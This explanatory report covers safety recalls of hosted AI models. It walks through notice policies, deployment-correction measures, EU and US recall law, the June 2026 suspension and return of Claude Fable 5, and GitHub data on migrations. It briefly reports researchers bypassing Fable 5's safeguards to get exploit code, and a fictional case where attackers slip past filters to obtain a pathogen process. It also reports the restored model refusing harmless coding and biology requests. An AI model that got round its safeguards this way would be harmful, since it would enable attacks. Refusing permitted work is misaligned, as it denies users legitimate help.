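# Recalling a deployed AI model for safety reasons: customers, data, migration and incentives

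## What is a safety recall of an AI model, and how does it differ from a retirement?

A safety recall of an AI model is its withdrawal from all or most of its users because it is or may be dangerous. The withdrawal can last a few days or be permanent. The word comes from cars and medicines, where a manufacturer that discovers a defect after the sale tries to get the product back or repair it. European Union law uses the word more narrowly. Most commercial AI models run on computers that the developer or its partner controls, so customers have nothing to send back. Their software sends text to the model over the internet and stops getting answers when someone switches the model off.

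Some early shutdowns did little damage. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. The paper raises the concern that companies would become less willing to pull a model once many other products ran on it. Shutting such a model down can break those products, which in some industries could cause deaths or large financial losses, so a company considering a recall has to weigh that harm against the harm of leaving the model running.

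### From the weights to the end user

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same until somebody trains the model again. A model version is one fixed set of weights, sold under one name from one date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats each version as a separate product. A version does not wear out, so a model from 2024 handles a request today just as it did in its first week.

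The same model name can refer to different weights over time. Google offers aliases that always point to the newest stable version, so a customer can end up on a different model without changing its own code. Some customers also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base model.

Several firms may stand between a model's weights and the person reading its answer. The developer trains the model. A cloud reseller sells access to it, often alongside rival models. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, its cloud platform sells access to Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse and DeepSeek's models as well as Google's own Gemini. A business customer builds a product on the model, such as a tool that drafts insurance letters, and the end user works with that product,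 perhaps without knowing which model it uses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on models in use, separates these roles because different people usually hold them and each can get around a safeguard in a different way. Anyone whose product, work or routine relies on the model is a dependent customer.

The companies that offer a model do not all withdraw it on the same day. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to platforms Anthropic operates; Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude keep their own schedules. A single company can also have two schedules. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left the ChatGPT app in March 2026 but stayed available through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5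 Flash on its developer API to a newer model, but in mid-November its cloud platform still listed the old one as supported. In an ordinary retirement, these gaps let customers keep using the model elsewhere, but in a safety recall they leave a dangerous model in use.

### Restrictions, rollbacks and shutdown

Before O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already had recommendations for deactivating AI systems that do not behave as intended, and a US Senate hearing had recently discussed mechanisms for recalling dangerous models. Their paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out in detail how developers could restrict or withdraw the most advanced models after release. Their process follows the way computer-security teams respond to break-ins, and their list of measures draws heavily on an earlier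 catalog by Toby Shevlane and others. They argued that testing before release, the focus of most public work at the time, would miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model interacts with real users and other systems, and others arise later, when somebody finds a way to make an existing model more capable, for instance by connecting it to outside tools.

They called the measures "deployment corrections" and sorted them into five groups:

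1. User-based restrictions: the developer blocks people with a record of misuse, or admits only those on an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits: it caps the number of prompts that a customer can send in an hour.
3. Capability or feature restrictions: it filters out certain outputs, such as the genome sequences of viruses.
4. Use case restrictions: it forbids high-stakes applications, such as driving a car.
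5. Shutdown: it takes the model off the market, and in the extreme case destroys it.

Every measure on the list short of shutdown is a restriction, which keeps the model running but cuts off some users, uses or features. A recall takes the model off the market altogether. A rollback is similar to a recall, but the developer withdraws a new version and returns its users to an earlier one. The earlier version then serves as the fallback, which is whatever replaces the recalled model. A fallback can also be a manual process.

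O'Brien and colleagues wrote two fictional cases that show when a restriction is enough. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that the model can now power software agents that run continuously. Some of these agents end up in a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers it had already approved, such as emergency services, which works because the danger came from the volume of use. In the other case, attackers use a rival's leaked model to write prompts that get past a company's filters faster than its engineers can patch them, and the model's outputs include a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but removes the model for everyone because the attackers could break into the approved accounts and continue.

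The two cases differ in whether the developer can tell dangerous use from the rest. Developers have become better at this. Since November 11, 2026, Google has let resellers and app makers attach an anonymous label for each end user to their requests, so that it can trace a violation to one person instead of cutting off the whole customer. It also sells versions of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity work only to an approved list of customers. Such measures should make full recalls rarer. They help much less when the problem is the model's own behavior, such as deceiving its users, because then an honest customer's requests are dangerous too.

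### What developers promise before a retirement

A retirement is the planned end of a model for commercial or technical reasons, announced in advance. Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. The industry term is "deprecation", but sellers define it differently. OpenAI uses it for a model that still works but has an end date, while DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells models, uses it for a model that is no longer available. What matters to a customer is the notice period, the time between the announcement and the date the model shuts down.

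OpenAI currently promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for specialized variants and image models. Preview models, which are early releases that it advises against using for critical work, may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model, and is giving Claude Opus 4.5 exactly 60, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. Google sets no minimum number of days on its cloud platform. It announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and closes the old model to new users a month before retirement.

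A reseller may promise more or less notice of a model's retirement than the developer does. DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice, while Microsoft sets the retirement date on the day a model launches, 18 months ahead.

None of these promises is very firm. An older copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered six months' notice, three times the present minimum. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14. That is three months' notice for models that do not look like previews or specialized variants, and a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the required notice was missing. Google told users on September 18 that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice, but 45 days later it gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 29 days' notice. Gemini 4 Argon went on general sale on October 13, and Releasebot's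 *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows that by December 1 Google had set December 15 as its last day. Google makes shutdowns less disruptive by passing requests to a newer model, where other sellers return an error. The newer model may still reject settings that the old one accepted, as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro does.

### What changes when the reason is safety

A safety recall may come with no notice. OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement on shortened notice when a model has compliance or security problems. In August 2026 OpenAI still promised in *Deprecations* to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but by November it had removed that sentence, leaving no stated minimum. The exception is sound because, if people are misusing a model,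 notice gives them more time to do so and a reason to hurry. But customers who have done nothing wrong must then carry out a reactive migration, moving their software to another model after the old one has stopped.

A recall can also come much earlier in a model's life than a retirement. Zhang and colleagues followed versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. The median version was eleven months old when its developer announced its retirement and sixteen months old when the developer stopped serving it. By the time of the announcement, its share of the marketplace's revenue had fallen to a fortieth of its peak. Its actual revenue had fallen far less, because the market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so retirements still affect many paying customers. OpenRouter's buyers are also the ones who switch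 most easily, and large firms with tested installations probably move more slowly. Still, by the time of a retirement, most buyers have had newer models available for months. A recall may come in the first weeks, when customers have just finished building on the model and nothing better is on sale.

Nobody needs to argue about the reason for a retirement, but the reason for a recall may be secret. If a developer explains exactly how users got dangerous material out of a model, it publishes a method that may also work on other companies' models that are still running. In the airborne rabies case, the company informs regulators and industry partners, who meet to discuss whether other models must be withdrawn too. The reason for a recall may also be open to dispute. O'Brien and colleagues describe catastrophic risks from AI as highly uncertain, and any monitoring sensitive enough to catch a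 real danger early will sometimes raise a false alarm. A customer can therefore lose a model because of evidence that it cannot see and might not accept.

After a retirement, customers tend to move to a newer model that the developer recommends and usually considers better, whereas after a recall they are likely to go back to an older or weaker model, or to human staff. An older model from the same developer may have the same flaw, because successive versions often share training data, methods and filters. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include in their fifth group the option of pulling one or more previous versions along with the current one, when nobody yet knows whether going back would solve the problem. A customer whose emergency plan is to use last year's model from the same company could lose both models at the same time.

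Finally, a recalled model may come back, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in 2026. This return to service, called redeployment, usually follows a fix. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer test whether the fix works, perhaps with outside certification. Their stronger measures include a ban on redeployment until an independent reviewer approves. The possibility that the model will return makes a recall harder for dependent customers to plan for than a retirement. In a retirement they have a date and can rebuild once, but in a recall they have to guess whether to rebuild now or wait, and a wrong guess means either needless work or a longer outage.

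### Hosted models and open weights

Whether a developer can take a model back depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so the operator can change one setting and make the next request fail. On Anthropic's API, a request for a retired model returns a "not found" error. The operator doesn't need to send customers anything or get their cooperation, so a complete recall can take minutes, provided that every partner with a copy of the weights also acts. A car recall is harder to complete because owners can ignore the recall letter.

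An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. If the developer later finds the model dangerous, it can delete the download page and ask cloud companies to stop offering the model. DigitalOcean, for instance, runs later Llama versions for its customers and could switch them off. But copies on other people's machines keep working, and their owners can pass them on. Requests to those copies don't reach the developer, so it can't block them and often can't tell who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into the weights, and that the controls that may survive are those on a platform outside the model, which a person running it at home does not use.

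A hosted model can also become impossible to recall if its weights are stolen or carelessly handled. The attackers in the airborne rabies case succeed because another company's weights leaked, and that company cannot recall them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about which partners hold copies.

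## Who can order a recall, and what happened when Claude Fable 5 was pulled?

A developer can recall its own hosted model at any time, but a government's power to force a recall is newer and much less settled. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes such a power. The United States has no equivalent law, but in June 2026 its government sent Anthropic an export-control letter, and within hours Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were offline worldwide. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in an AI newsletter, no government intervention had ended general access to a model before.

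### Recall powers in the EU AI Act

The Act treats recall and withdrawal as separate measures, though most people would describe both as taking a product off the market. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the definitions, defines recall as getting an AI system back from deployers (the businesses or public bodies that use it in their work), taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A company that stops selling its hiring software has withdrawn it, and if it also disables the software that employers already use, it has recalled it. The distinction matters mostly for software that customers run themselves, because the provider of a hosted model can do both at once by switching it off.

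Many of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring or credit decisions and the AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under *Article 20*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and any importers and deployers. This duty is not yet in force because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it when it took effect on July 27, 2026. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, most high-risk obligations will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

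The postponement does not affect the separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to back such requests with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed 9 billion euros.

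The article sets stricter conditions for requiring a provider to reduce a risk than for ordering a recall, which is a far harsher measure. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious, substantiated grounds for concern about a risk to the Union as a whole. A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

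This procedure suits a slow-moving dispute better than an emergency. According to Christoph, the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small, and even fewer outside experts are able to evaluate them. Article 93 also omits the details a dependent customer would most want to know, namely how much notice it will get and what the provider must do before the model can return.

### What US law provides

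No US federal or state statute specifically gives an official the power to recall an AI model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous systems, found that Congress had enacted no such statute and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose. California came closest in 2024 with a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026 a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which remains a bill.

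President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, and it still leaves open who, if anyone, may order a deployed model halted.

Other countries have not gone much further. Perez examined forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. Perez also had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening showed no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible and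 the harm was informational, economic or societal, the obstacles were mostly legal or institutional. For physical harms and for AI agents, they were mostly technical. The 80 percent figure may be too high, since companies may switch a system off without telling the press, but the split between legal and technical obstacles suggests that better off-switches would solve only part of the problem.

The government had no recall statute, so it used export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license to export a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to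 that person's home country. By using the letter and this rule together, the department could bar most of the world's population from using a model in a single evening.

### From release to shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and met no objection.

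Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A couple of weeks before the June order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials threatened export controls because a foreign company they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked that access.

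On the evening of June 11, Amazon warned the administration that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. The two sides give different accounts of the deadline. Digital Today, summarizing a Politico report, says it was 24 hours, but a source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

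Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), he warned of criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not order a general shutdown, but it applied immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

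### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In the letter, Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he denied that it rested on a phone call from Amazon and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

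Other people on the government's side complained more about the company than about the model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and the company had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking described a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A company's attitude is relevant to a recall if it means nobody will fix the defect. But a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic may have declined to take the model down but been willing to work on a fix.

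Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps, so recalling models over such gaps would stop new releases across the industry.

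Anthropic later tested its claim on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom it had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. The government has not published an analysis that addresses their objections.

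Still, the tests do not fully address the government's concern. They cover what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, whereas an administration official told Axios that other models were no threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By Anthropic's own account, the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Someone who feared that a larger gap in the safeguards would soon be found could reasonably worry about a small one, even if nothing dangerous had come through it. Anthropic replied that it had several layers of defense, including monitoring, for which it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days. The two sides disagreed about how much a minor failure in one layer reveals about the rest, and showing that other models can do the same task does not settle that disagreement.

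### How the models came back

The Commerce Department planned to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff on June 15, and the company also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and the White House science adviser. In a second letter, sent on June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list has more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

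So the less protected product came back first. That order is easier to explain if the government was worried mainly about who could reach the underlying model, rather than only about Fable 5's filters.

On June 30 Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a license any more, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to target the behavior in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

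It is unclear whether the new classifier or the promises persuaded the government. Lutnick's public explanation was that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests, which could refer to either.

### What customers met

On the night of June 12, business software that called Fable 5 directly stopped getting answers and needed another model. Finding every such call could be hard. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and to ask whether outside vendors were still sending work to the suspended models. A business that had set its software to adopt the newest model automatically could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to.

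The obvious fallback was Opus 4.8, from the same company, but the firm advised caution here too. Before switching, a business might need to check what it had promised its own customers, what its data-handling rules allowed and whether its industry required it to validate the replacement. Changing a model's name in the code can take minutes, but a bank or hospital may be unable to use the new model until someone approves it.

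Access returned in stages. On July 1 Fable 5 was back in Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds waited somewhat longer. Organizations outside the United States that used Mythos 5 for defense also waited longer than American ones, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its international partners.

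The terms had also changed. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and would then have to buy credits to use the model. Users complained, and Anthropic extended the period to July 12.

The restored model was also more restrictive. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that within days some users were reporting refusals of basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic has published no figures for how many harmless requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't tell how much less useful the fix made the model. A business that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days could not rely on those results in July,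 because Opus 4.8 would now answer some of its requests.

### Was the damage small?

*Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, argues that the models were withdrawn too soon after release for their loss to cause large businesses substantial harm. It says that many organizations had access for testing but most had not yet built the models into products, and that consumers were paying a considerable premium to use Fable 5. The argument is plausible because large companies seldom put a new model into production within three days, and those that were only testing could go back to what they had used the week before.

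Forrester offered no measurements, however, and wrote before the models had returned. At least one small company reported much worse effects. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology firm with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports the company's claim that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. No court examined the claim, and a company seeking an injunction has a strong incentive to describe its losses as urgent. But a start-up's product can come to depend on a new model within a few days, especially if older models could not do the job.

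Cybersecurity teams were another exception. Some had been working with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April, so the argument from three days of use doesn't fit them well. An article from CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, concluded that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders. Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies, but neither outlet quantified the harm.

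Forrester is probably right about large businesses, but the model's age was only one reason. They could also switch to Opus 4.8 and rival models, which stayed online. That depended on the government treating Fable 5 as uniquely dangerous. If officials had accepted that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's researchers had shown, and still considered it grounds for a recall, they would have had to pull those models too. Customers would then have lost both their fallback and products they had relied on for longer. The June case is therefore weak evidence of how much disruption would follow the recall of a model that has been in use for a year. Forrester's analysts made a similar point when they warned that the next suspension might not come so early.

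### A restriction in law and a recall in effect

Legally, Lutnick imposed an export restriction, which O'Brien and colleagues' scheme classes as a user-based restriction. It became a recall because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. If it had been able to, Americans could have kept using both models.

The order was also a safety measure, at least in part, since it followed a report about a failed safeguard and the models returned after Anthropic had repaired it. But it restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, while British hospitals and Anthropic's own Canadian engineers were locked out. A foreign-intelligence concern explains the choice better, though not fully, because the regulation that Lutnick cited covers military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, and he applied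 it to every foreigner. Some observers suspected a third motive, punishment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Neither fact proves that motive, but a process with published evidence would have left less room for suspicion.

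Better identity checks could keep the next restriction from turning into a recall. But as Forrester observed, Anthropic would not be the only company that had to shut out foreigners. The cloud companies that resell a model and the businesses that build on it would have to do the same. That would mean collecting the citizenship of a great many employees and subscribers, a large intrusion on privacy to prepare for a rare event.

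It is also doubtful whether export law covers a hosted model, since foreign users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never its weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

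The government's best reply may be that access slowly transfers the technology, since a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt this. Engineers can, with difficulty, work out a finished program's source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because an answer that would help someone build a cyberweapon may itself be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

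No court has decided the question. Legion dropped its suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. The government can therefore send another such letter at any time, and a developer would probably have to comply before contesting it.

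### What a statutory process would have added

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to recall a model. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model when an outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. When a Republican congressman pressed Kessler on the bureau's approach, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

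The strongest argument for Kessler's position is speed. A letter can take effect the same evening, sooner than any process with hearings and expert reports could. If attackers were already using a model against power stations, waiting for a panel would be a serious mistake. But a statute can allow an immediate order and require the review afterward. In June that review would have had a fairly narrow technical task, to determine whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models did not and whether it made a wider failure more likely. CAISI had the staff to investigate. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Kessler attributed the government's risk assessments to CAISI, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the agency thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.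 A duty to publish the assessment would have made this public within days.

A statute could also require officials to consider lesser measures first. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the country lacks proportionate remedies. The technical remedy for Fable 5 was itself a restriction, a stricter filter that took Anthropic up to two weeks to train. If the danger was real, some other protection was needed during that time. The company might have blocked a much broader class of security questions, which would have annoyed programmers but left the model available for everything else. Nobody has shown that this would have been enough, but it seems no one was required to consider it.

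The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, which risked locking out some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick did not lift that bar for Mythos 5 until two weeks later. An exemption for those doing the repair would have avoided this problem, and any recall law should include one.

The EU's procedure would have supplied some of what was missing, although the Commission's power did not start until August. The June dispute ended with a fix and a set of promises, much as a structured dialogue under Article 93 might. Anthropic's commitments to the US government are voluntary, but the Commission could have made such promises binding by formal decision. The same rules would also have applied to Anthropic's rivals. In the United States, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, also without a statute setting out what it had to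 prove.

Neither system would have helped customers much. Legion and the cybersecurity teams needed to know how long the outage would last and what would end it, but in June Anthropic could tell its customers only that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A statute could require a first review within a fixed number of days and written conditions for redeployment, so that customers who depend on the model could decide whether to wait or rebuild.

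## What breaks for businesses when a model disappears?

Developers retire models far more often than they recall them, so most evidence on what happens to software that loses its model comes from retirements. In the largest study, *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits that moved an application off a retired model. A commit is a saved change with a date and a short message describing it. The search returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and September 2026.

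Kim then compiled a table of 46 retirements from the official pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched commits to it. A commit counted only if its message named the retired model and contained a verb such as "migrate" or "replace". This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down. Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 and judged that only 62 percent were real moves away from the model. Many of the others only updated a list of models or documentation.

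In the raw data, 72 percent of the commits came after the shutdown date. This figure was too low because false matches were more common before shutdown than after it. After correcting for them, Kim estimates that 82 percent of migrations were reactive (95 percent confidence interval, 79 to 84). The most bookmarked projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late moves was 73 percent both the first time and afterward, though projects made their fixes sooner in later retirements.

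Only some of the 82 percent involved an application that broke. The two readers classed 40 percent of the genuine late migrations in the sample as repairs to a working product that had failed. Another 45 percent looked like planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent were tidying up. Some programmers had presumably stopped using the model in time and deleted its name from the code later. On these figures, roughly a third of all migrations were emergency repairs. That may be an undercount, because hurried programmers don't always write down what went wrong.

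### Does longer notice help?

OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, and 14 percent of the migrations Kim found were late. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, as its current policy allows, and 86 percent were late.

Kim fitted a regression across retirements to estimate how the length of notice affects the odds of a late migration. The odds are the number of late migrations for each one made in time, so if 80 percent are late, the odds are 4 to 1. The regression uses the natural logarithm of the notice period, so halving the notice from 120 days to 60 has the same effect as halving it from 60 to 30.

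With a coefficient of −1.52, cutting notice from 365 days to 60 multiplies the odds of a late migration by about 16, because a year is 6.08 times as long as 60 days and 6.08 raised to the power 1.52 is about 16. The share of migrations that are late rises by a smaller factor. If 14 percent are late with a year's notice, the odds are about 0.16, and multiplying them by 16 gives about 2.5, or roughly 72 percent late with 60 days' notice.

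The size of the effect is uncertain. Correcting for false matches brings the multiplier down to about 12. Adding Google's retirements, for which Kim had to assume the notice periods, brings it below 6. The result also depends heavily on the Assistants API. There is no clear pattern among the retirements with between 60 and 234 days' notice. OpenAI gave almost exactly six months for both GPT-4 Turbo preview and GPT-4 Vision preview, but the late shares were 59 and 97 percent. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code instead of changing a name, which may have made people plan ahead. A year's notice probably does help, but the evidence that six months is much better than two is weak.

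A shutdown date that moves seems to have little effect on when programmers migrate. Google first published an "earliest" shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, then set March 31, 2026, and then postponed it to June 1. From February through July, programmers moved off the model at a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week, with no rush before or after the shutdown. By contrast, in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku on a fixed date, fixes were 25 times their earlier weekly rate.

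When a model is recalled without notice, every migration is reactive, so the regression adds no information. But the retirements suggest that a few days' warning would not reach many of the people who need it. Several programmers in Kim's data learned of a retirement only when their software failed. Developers often send the warning to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor.

### How the software fails

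The simplest failure is an error message. On the night Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped abruptly, and the script got a "not found" error that recommended Opus 4.8. When a product shows such an error to its users, its owner soon learns of the problem.

Silent failures can last much longer. Programmers often write code that catches an error and substitutes another output so that the user doesn't see a crash. When the model is gone, this code can return an empty result or an apologetic chat message, which monitoring software may record as a normal reply. One application in Kim's data that was supposed to identify dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after the shutdown. Another had failed unnoticed for weeks. The readers found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine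 migrations, or 8 percent. The true share could be higher, since unnoticed failures produce no commits.

Changing the model's name does not always restore service, because the replacement may reject the old settings, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's replacement does. In Kim's data, about 7.5 percent of the matched commit messages mentioned changes to such settings, including the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the output is.

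Pinning a model version can also cause an outage. A customer may ask for a dated version, such as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 22, 2024, so that an update can't change the answers. Once that version is gone, requests for it fail. Pinning is still good practice, and the risk seems small. The readers agreed that pinning had caused the trouble in only 6 of 118 migrations.

### How much work is the repair?

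The median migration changed two files and added 14 lines of code, but the size of a migration depended heavily on what the application did with the model.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only (sends text, uses the reply) | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agent (lets the model use tools) | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval (looks up documents for the model) | 8% | 7 | 155 |
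| Fine-tuned | 2% | 14 | 693 |

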